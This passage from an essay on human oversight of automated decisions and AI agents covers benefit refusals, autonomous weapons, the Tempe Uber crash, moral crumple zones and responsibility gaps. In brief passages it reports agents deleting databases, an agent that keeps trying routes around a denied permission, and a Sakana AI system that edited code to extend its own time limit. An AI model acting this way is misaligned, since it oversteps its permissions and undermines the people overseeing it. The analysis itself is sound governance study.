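| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that the agent might have taken | None |
| Interface | Enters details for a claimant who can't use the website | During the conversation |

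People can correct more than plain mistakes. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. People may also correct bias, such as by checking matches from facial recognition software that makes more errors with Black women than with white men. An automated reviewer could be better than caseworkers at spotting miscounted payslips and still miss a fact that isn't in the file.

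Software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human review were wrong. Among those a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were still wrong, and review may not account for the whole improvement because the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways.

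Resilience demands more of people when they have less time to respond to a failure. A pilot has seconds to respond if the autopilot puts the plane into a nosedive, while a benefits office whose software fails on Monday can bring in extra staff on Tuesday, provided they still know how to assess a claim.

Someone who justifies a decision needs to understand it but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. A person whose role is only to slow a process down doesn't even need to understand the decisions. For example, Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade, which would work however little thought the person gave each one.

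The "warm body" role protects the worker but sometimes harms the people the decision affects. Keeping drivers in lorries saves their jobs but could cause more accidents than automated lorries would. Professionals rarely cite job protection as the reason to keep them. They tend to argue that they are needed to correct errors, a claim their employers can test.

The evidence on fading attention therefore applies mainly to correcting errors before they do harm and taking over in an emergency. Most of the other roles require someone with enough time, information and authority, and the city can usually choose when to involve that person.

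### Decisions made by a person or heard by one

The dignity argument holds that people deserve more than automated processing when a decision matters greatly to them. A program that refuses a claim works from what Crootof and colleagues, following the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, call the claimant's "data shadow". The claimant has no chance to say that the records misrepresent her life. This can injure her even if the refusal is correct, because the city has treated her as an object with certain properties.

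The strong form of the argument is that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite", and it doesn't easily explain why a bored official who applies a rigid rule shows more respect than a program that applies the same rule. The weaker form is that a person shows respect by doing particular things, such as taking unusual circumstances into account or giving the claimant a chance to reply. This avoids the problem, but it also implies that software could show some of the same respect if it did those things well.

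The argument also applies much more to decisions where someone's dignity is at stake, such as a prison sentence, than to decisions such as which sewers need repair. Crootof and colleagues think there could be reason to keep judges central to sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

European law gives the argument some support. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include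 suitable safeguards.

The exceptions allow a program to decide first and a person to listen afterwards. Suppose the benefits agent proposes 2,000 refusals a year. A caseworker who spends five minutes reviewing each one needs about 167 hours. If the agent instead decided first and one claimant in ten asked for a hearing, the same hours would allow 50 minutes for each of 200 hearings. The caseworker could ask questions, look at documents the agent never saw and explain the result.

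This arrangement seems to show claimants more respect than having someone spend five minutes on their file without their knowledge. But it helps only those who ask, and people who are ill, frightened of officials or unable to read the letter may not. Those who do ask may lose their homes while they wait. Anyone who thinks a person must make the decision, and not just hear complaints about it, will find the arrangement inadequate for something as serious as an eviction.

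### Weapons that select people

A person who has been killed cannot appeal the decision to kill them, so if human judgement has to be part of that decision, it must come at the moment of the attack or earlier. Much of the recent debate on autonomous weapons is about whether earlier judgement is enough or a person must decide at the moment of the attack.

In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues that a person must choose at the moment of killing because the decision to end a life "requires a conscience". With an autonomous weapon, a commander may have authorised its use, but nobody knowingly chooses the particular death. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, which also seems to apply to an operator who approves each target without looking. Supporters of the objection need to explain why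 an artillery crew, who may never see the people they kill, exercise enough conscience when they choose where to fire, while someone who sets an autonomous weapon's search area does not.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest. It shares the ethical objection, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also relies on practical ones. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a civilian bus that has been carrying soldiers may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon strikes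 it.

These examples suggest that a person can make the decision in advance if the facts that justify it will still hold when the machine acts. A tank will probably still be a military target in an hour, but a soldier could surrender at any moment.

Governments have been working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States would secure this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They would also have to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. Most of these measures are structural safeguards. The commander exercises judgement in setting the limits and need not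 approve each attack.

A philosophical account of control supports this approach. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven linked control to moral responsibility. On their account, a process is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant reasons for and against acting and the people responsible can be said to own it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch continuously. But a weapon that can't recognise surrender fails the first condition, however carefully its commander set the limits, because it can't respond to one of the strongest reasons not to fire.

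People can set sensible limits on a weapon only if they know what it will do within them. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected that the group had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. The draft that the ICRC discussed in August again included a similar requirement.

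The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important but said that states should choose its forms for themselves. Under that position, a government could accept human control without changing its practices.

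On 21 November, the conference in Geneva agreed only to extend the talks by two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The decision leaves open whether a person must choose each human target or only the conditions under which a weapon may choose.

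### Formal and real authority

A caseworker who approves refusals without reading them is a problem for every version of the dignity argument. No person has considered the claimant's circumstances, and any explanation the caseworker gives later is a guess about what the agent did. A claimant who discovers this could reasonably feel more insulted than if the city had told her that a program decided.

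The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the caseworker's position in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects, some of them terrible, and each may or may not learn what the projects would yield. A superior who has learned this picks the project she prefers. One who hasn't does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough. If the superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate in effect decides with probability:

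(1 − E) × e

The superior keeps the formal right to decide. If a caseworker studies one refusal in ten (E = 0.1) and the agent always has a recommendation (e = 1), the agent has real authority over 90 per cent of refusals. Giving the caseworker more files lowers E and shifts more real authority to the agent, even though the city's rules stay the same.

The model also shows that approving unread proposals can be sensible. But it assumes that an informed subordinate knows which projects are terrible. An agent that wrongly issues a refusal because it counted a payslip twice hasn't detected its error, so the caseworker who defers to it has less protection than the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

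Status and expertise do not guarantee real authority. Judges have the formal right to reject an AI system's advice, but *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on the EU's AI Act, concludes that judges who use high-risk systems cannot oversee them alone because the task is too big.

### What an unread signature is worth

Requiring a signature can still help when nobody reads the file, because it slows the agent down. If each click takes ten seconds, a caseworker can approve at most 2,160 refusals in six hours, so a faulty agent can't refuse every claim in the city overnight. That is a protection, but a software cap could limit refusals to 50 a day without employing anyone to click.

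A named official also gives claimants someone to contact, which is valuable if that official can reopen the case. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do." The clerk takes the complaints, and perhaps the blame, without being able to help.

The best argument for requiring a caseworker's signature is that she can refuse to give it. A caseworker who has approved everything for months might read in the newspaper that the agent is rejecting disabled claimants, and stop signing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her formal authority lets her take back real authority as soon as she learns of a problem. But people may not use this power when their jobs depend on speed, as happened with many of the employees who reviewed Australia's Robodebt notices. The city could also let a few people suspend the agent, which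 would stop all of its rejections and not just those sent to one caseworker.

Ben Green objects, however, that human oversight lends legitimacy to faulty systems. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. A city could therefore make its refusals more acceptable by having a person sign them, without making them more accurate or fair. The public might then put less pressure on the city to fix the agent.

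The signature could also weaken the claimant's legal position. Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to add a person and argue that the article no longer applies. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and rules out a token gesture. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But to rely on these protections, a claimant may first have to show that nobody really considered her case, which requires evidence that the city holds.

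For routine refusals, Green's charge seems stronger than the defence. A cap, an appeals office and a power to suspend the agent can provide the same protection as a caseworker's signature on an unread file, without giving claimants the false impression that someone has read it. The city would do better to say openly that the agent decides these cases and use the caseworkers' hours for hearings. An eviction is different because a hearing may come too late, so the city has good reason to require a person's decision beforehand, as long as that person has the power to say no and few enough cases to read each one.

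## How blame moves when a safeguard fails

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had both control and knowledge. Control means they could have prevented the harm, and knowledge means they knew, or should have known, what would happen. An employee who approves the deletion of a customer database because a colleague labelled it "test" has control but lacks knowledge. A coworker who notices the mistake but can't stop the deletion lacks control.

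People can also be responsible for putting themselves in such a position. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. It applies only if, when making that choice, the person could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that followed.

Deploying an AI agent makes these conditions hard to meet, whichever safeguard a company relies on. Someone who approves commands one at a time can refuse any of them but may not know what a setup script will do. Someone who monitors the agent may see a deletion only when it is too late. The engineers who set the agent's permissions have time and control, but they can't know which commands it will later run, and each may be in charge of only one setting.

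*The three year test*, an article from the business school IMD, sets a higher standard. It says people can answer for a decision only if they understood the context, weighed the options and could have chosen differently. Hardly anyone who delegates work to an agent could then answer for what it does. That standard seems too strict, because people can still answer for their decision to delegate.

### The moral crumple zone

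The front of a car crumples in a crash to absorb some of the force and protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that people can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame when it fails. She called a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it a moral crumple zone.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze. French investigators listed the crew's mistakes, problems with training, and problems with the feedback the plane gave its crew. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.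 CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing and had started to replace the sensors.

Elish traces part of this to the way regulators certify autopilots. Under their rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, so the failure is attributed to the pilot. Permission prompts could have the same effect. If an agent asks before it deletes a database and the user clicks "approve", the software has worked as designed. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents risk becoming moral crumple zones because companies treat them as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job.

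Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone knows much about it. Her cases explain how blame can shift to an operator, but she chose them as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often it does.

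### The death in Tempe

Elish's article begins with a death in Tempe, Arizona, whose legal consequences took another four years to settle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel of a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

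The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It recognised that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber relied on Vasquez to step in, and had programmed the software to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that would only make the crash less severe.

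Vasquez's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for nearly a third of that time. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. Her lawyers, however, claimed that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

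Uber had removed two protections that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars.

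Uber could have checked on its operators through cameras inside the cars, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few checks they made had caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, although its software could not account for them.

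The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It also described Vasquez's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which suggests Uber should have expected some operators to become distracted. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

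Prosecutors do assign blame. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the question of charges to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter gave no reasons and was sent eight months before NTSB adopted its findings. As Shepardson reported for Reuters, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame.

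| | What they controlled | What they knew or could have known | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | The brakes and steering, with two to four seconds to react if she was watching | Uber's ban on phones, and that people crossed the road there | Guilty plea and probation |
| Uber | The emergency braking, the size of the crew and the checks on operators | That operators used phones, and that the software did not expect jaywalkers | No charges, but Arizona suspended its tests |
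| State of Arizona | Whether Uber could test on public roads, and on what terms | That it had no process for judging whether a test was safe | Criticism and recommendations from NTSB |

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's definition. She had enough control to prevent the death and knew that she had to watch the road, so it is reasonable to blame her. If she chose to watch television, tracing also makes her responsible for the inattention that followed. It is harder to explain why only she faced a criminal charge, when Uber's managers had months to consider the decisions that she had a few seconds to correct. Prosecutors might have struggled to prove that any one manager committed a crime, but Polk didn't say in the letter whether this was the reason.

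### How people divide blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether people blame human drivers more than the automation they share a car with in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, revised for journal publication in 2020). Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. In most of the stories, one driver controlled the car and a second could override the first. Each driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

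When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the driver at fault received an average blame rating above 80 and the other about 20. But when both made mistakes, because the first driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, human drivers were rated about 17 points higher than the machines they shared the car with.

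The difference arose mainly because participants judged the machine less harshly when a human also failed to act. In the second study, they gave a fully autonomous car and its maker an average score of 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. When the car had a human backup driver who also failed to act, the score fell to 60, although the machine had done the same thing. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the lower score.

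The researcher Iyad Rahwan said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore its manufacturers. Awad and colleagues thought the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 followed this pattern. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry, and a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this.

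The discount is limited. A score of 60 is far above the 20 for a driver who did nothing wrong, so the backup driver took on only a small part of the machine's blame. The effect also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five. Participants rated only a short story, and a jury that has heard weeks of evidence might judge differently.

A later experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022, bears more directly on Elish's argument. Participants recognised that partial automation had made a driver less able to avoid a crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. If people reason this way about AI agents, telling the public how hard an agent is to monitor may do little to protect the employee who failed to monitor it from blame.

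### Harms that nobody seems to answer for

Another worry about safeguards that work without a watcher is that nobody will be responsible when they fail. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, where nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible for a harm. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can act on patterns that nobody wrote and that its makers may not be able to read. If neither maker nor operator could have predicted what it did, Matthias argued, it would be unjust to blame either.

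Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose one bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this attack, and punishing the weapon would be meaningless. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

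A different problem arises when many people each have a little control. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson still held officials responsible, but he wanted to judge each one by what that person had contributed and known, instead of blaming whoever was in charge or everyone together.

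Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, with the Therac-25 as an example. Elish writes that Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. The PocketOS deletion involved at least four companies: the makers of the model and of the coding agent, the cloud host, and PocketOS itself. Each can point to something another could have done. According to an article on AIhub, autonomous systems also act faster than people can intercept them, so the contributors may have no chance to correct each other's mistakes.

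Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), describes a third arrangement, the accountability sink, in which people affected by a decision can find nobody who will answer for it. An airline passenger bumped from an overbooked flight can complain to the employee at the gate, but that employee did not make the policy and can't change it. The people who can change it never meet the passenger. A city might program its benefits agent to refuse any claim with an undated letter from a landlord. Claimants would complain to caseworkers who had no say in the rule, and the committee that wrote it might never learn that it was making people homeless.

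Unlike Matthias's gap, a sink can exist when someone clearly had control and knowledge. The committee chose the rule and could have predicted its effects. But the city has cut the committee off from the people who would tell it that the rule was wrong, so the committee is less likely to fix it.

### Whether one safeguard concentrates blame and the other spreads it

These arguments suggest that relying on a human watcher concentrates blame unfairly on the person with the least control, while relying on structural safeguards spreads it so widely that nobody is held responsible. A company that accepted these arguments would have to choose between the two outcomes.

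The car experiments count against the second half. Participants blamed the car and its maker more when the car was fully autonomous than when it had a human backup. But they rated the company as a whole, so the experiments can't show whether they would have blamed anyone inside it.

The aftermath of the 737 MAX crashes suggests that criminal blame for a badly designed safeguard may fall on the company and not on any individual. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud regulators. The only person prosecutors charged was a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Some people will think penalising the company is enough, since it had the power to prevent the crashes. Others will object that fines fall on shareholders, and that a manager who expects the company to pay has less reason to be careful.

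A watcher does not always have the least control. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code during the AI Security Institute's tests could keep it out by doing nothing, so it would have been fair to expect some care. Blaming a watcher is unfair when the job gave that person little chance to succeed, as with a programmer on the hundredth prompt of the day.

In Tempe, blame was spread across the many people at Uber who made decisions about braking, crews and cameras over many months, but it was also concentrated on the one person at the wheel that night. Elish argues that operators absorb the responsibility that a system's design leaves unassigned. On this view, spreading responsibility for the design helps concentrate blame on the operator, because the operator is the easiest person to find. A company can't escape the problem by adding a watcher, since someone still has to design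 the system that person watches.

Structural safeguards may make responsibility easier to trace. A permission system can record who gave an agent the right to delete data and when, whereas it is often hard to prove that someone clicked "approve" without reading. Vasquez was an exception because Uber's cameras recorded her. But a record of who changed a setting helps only if that person had the authority to refuse the change. Where blame goes therefore seems to depend more on whether a company can identify someone who had real authority over the safeguard than on whether it chose people or structures.

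### Whether the gap is real

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In a 2021 article, he argued that responsibility is a flexible set of practices. We can demand an explanation from one person, blame another and expect a third to put things right, even if none of them fits a single strict definition of responsibility. Someone may also be responsible even when we don't know who. Tigard thought these practices could extend to machines, for example by correcting or restricting one that causes harm.

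Some of our practices for assigning blame work better for agents than others. A company can restrict an agent that deletes a database, but the agent does not suffer from the restriction as an employee would from losing a job. Eric Brandwine of Amazon, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, says that fear of losing their jobs or going to jail deters people but not agents.

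A simpler reply to Matthias is that someone who deploys an unpredictable machine usually knows that it is unpredictable. A dog owner can't predict whom a dangerous dog will bite, but is still responsible for letting it off the lead in a playground. Anthropic has published how often its automated reviewer misses actions that go too far, so a company that relies on the reviewer knows that some harmful deletions will get through, even if it can't predict which ones. The company is therefore responsible for taking the risk, though it is less guilty than someone who deleted the data on purpose. A gap in responsibility could remain if an agent caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, but this gap narrows as accidents are published, because other companies then have reason to expect similar harm.

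John Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility, and argued in a 2022 article that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone. Suppose a city has one emergency flat and two families with equally strong claims to it. A caseworker who has to choose may feel guilty for years, however carefully she decides. If a program chose, nobody would have to feel that guilt. Danaher thought this had drawbacks but could be better than making people bear the guilt or pretend the choice was easy.

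This argument applies to few of the failures that worry companies. Deleting a customer database is not a tragic choice in Danaher's sense, because keeping the data would have wronged nobody. A city that calls its refusals tragic should expect people to ask why it has only one flat to offer. Someone also has to decide which claims count as equal before the program can choose between them.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observes that writers on AI use "accountability" in widely different ways. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is really four gaps, which have different causes and need different solutions. They can be illustrated with a benefits agent that wrongly refuses a claim and leaves a family homeless:

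- A culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame or punishment for the refusal.
- A moral accountability gap means that the people involved can't explain to the family, or to themselves, why it happened.
- A public accountability gap means that officials can't explain it to a court, the press or the city council.
- An active responsibility gap means that, before it happened, nobody saw it as their duty to prevent such refusals.

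This is the most useful of the three positions for deciding how to deploy an agent, because it shows that closing one gap can leave the others open. If a caseworker signs every refusal unread, the city has someone to punish, so the culpability gap appears to close. But the caseworker still can't explain the refusal to the family or to a court, and managers who think the signature makes the agent safe may feel less responsible for testing it. A moral crumple zone results when an organisation tries to close the culpability gap by blaming the wrong person.

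Danaher's argument might give a city reason to accept that nobody is guilty of choosing the wrong family for its last flat, but it gives the city no reason to accept being unable to explain the choice.

### The charge of liability laundering

Critics of human oversight have recently accused companies of creating such scapegoats to protect themselves. According to The Next Web, IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". The phrase compares human review to money laundering because an employee's approval can make the company's responsibility for a faulty agent look like the employee's mistake.

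Governments may be encouraging this. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) notes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, on the assumption that it preserves accountability. Crootof and colleagues complain that regulators often add people to automated systems in ways that set those people up to fail. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* offers an economic explanation. An AI system can produce another decision for almost nothing, but holding someone to account for it takes a person's time and attention. Organisations that don't have enough of either to do this for every decision use human review to keep up the appearance of responsibility.

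Some evidence supports the charge of laundering blame. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands, and study participants blamed a car and its maker less when the car had a human backup driver. These findings suggest that a company could gain some protection from blame by adding a reviewer who prevents little harm. But laundering is deliberate, and Elish says that moral crumple zones can arise by accident. Uber seems to have kept a single operator in each car because it wanted to run more cars and thought one person could do the job. The charge is fairer against a company that has measured how little its reviewers catch and still presents them as its main safeguard.

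Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM have a commercial interest in making this argument, because they all sell AI products and customers can use more of them if nobody has to approve each action. The automated oversight they might sell in place of human approval can launder liability as well as an employee can, although no employee goes to court. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* describes companies that respond to failures of human oversight by buying automated governance platforms, which use the same kind of unstable models as the systems they check. The platform produces a clean compliance report, which the company treats as proof of responsible deployment.

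Amazon proposes what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for, and whoever deployed it remains responsible if it causes an outage. This moves responsibility from a reviewer's click to the decision to deploy the agent, which someone had time to consider. It is fair only if that person also had a say in what the agent could do. An engineer whose manager insists on using an agent, with permissions that another team chose, would be as easy to identify after an accident as Vasquez was, and might have had less control.

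## Assigning responsibility before deployment

A company can decide who will answer for an AI agent before switching it on rather than after an accident. That person doesn't have to watch the agent. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions under which people stay in control of a machine that acts without them, and so responsible for it. The paper is mainly about weapons but also applies the conditions to self-driving cars.

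Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two conditions from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them going out to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition, because even a strong reason doesn't move them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second, because they chose to rely on chance and can't blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, much like the coin.

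### Tracking and tracing

Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. They describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

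An agent that closes abandoned accounts could make the same kind of mistake. It might be right a thousand times because nearly every account unopened for two years is abandoned. But if it would also delete an unopened account where a customer keeps her late father's letters, it is going by the last login date rather than the company's reason for closing accounts. A useful test would include accounts that look abandoned but aren't.

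Passi and Singh give an example of an agent that pursued its goal but ignored the reason for a limit. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Designers can also meet the tracking condition by changing a machine's surroundings. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under human control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists can't enter. A hard limit on an agent works the same way. If the agent can't recognise valuable records, the company can block its access to them.

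The second condition, tracing, extends the idea that a drunk driver's responsibility goes back to the decision to drink. With an autonomous system, responsibility may trace back through several people and machines. It has to reach at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the engineers who tested an automated reviewer know how often it misses dangerous commands, but think the operations manager is responsible for using it. The manager accepts that responsibility but believes the reviewer catches everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

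They see tracing as a way to prevent accidents as well as to assign blame, because a person who knows a system's limits and expects to answer for it has the knowledge and motivation to act early. That person need not be nearby when the system acts, so a deployment that relies on structural safeguards can meet the tracing condition. A deployment that relies on an employee clicking "approve" by reflex may not.

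A deployment can meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control of it. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them. Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control still has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to write into law. A company can more easily use the conditions as questions to ask before it deploys an agent.

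### What an owner takes on

Amazon's logs link each agent's actions to the employee it acted for. Eric Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end", and it is a form of tracing applied within an organisation. According to The Next Web, Brandwine told reporters in June 2026 that this accountability should make people think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to use them.

Most of the owner's work comes before the agent starts. Amazon uses fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine considers none of these foolproof. An agent asked to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it, and if it is told only that it lacks permission, it tries another way. Brandwine reports much better results from also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. An owner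 therefore has to give the agent reasons as well as limits, though an explanation can't replace a limit where a mistake would be irreversible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone can be responsible for an action they had no chance to see if they failed to check the system beforehand. Their example is a pilot whose aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. In the last few seconds, the pilot may have no time to judge whether the manoeuvre is right. But before the flight, the pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check can be responsible for the result. If the pilot did check, but the designers had left a fault that no reasonable check would reveal, the designers are responsible. The designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

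On this view, it is fair to hold an agent's owner responsible for what a reasonable check would have revealed, such as an account with permission to delete live data. She should not be held responsible in the same way for a weakness the supplier hid from her.

The owner also needs enough power to act on what she finds, as Passi and Singh argue for anyone who oversees an agent. She should at least be able to refuse a deployment, reduce the agent's permissions and stop it. Otherwise, she can do little when colleagues want an agent with broad access, as Brandwine says employees usually do.

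Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is done properly (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The people responsible must have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code is for developers, but a company that deploys agents could use the same division so that the person who owns a risk doesn't also certify that it is managed properly.

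### How the law moves the burden

A customer who loses her records needs to know whom she can sue and what she has to prove. She may not know or care which employee owned the agent. Liability law decides who pays after a loss like hers, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly sets duties that companies must meet beforehand.

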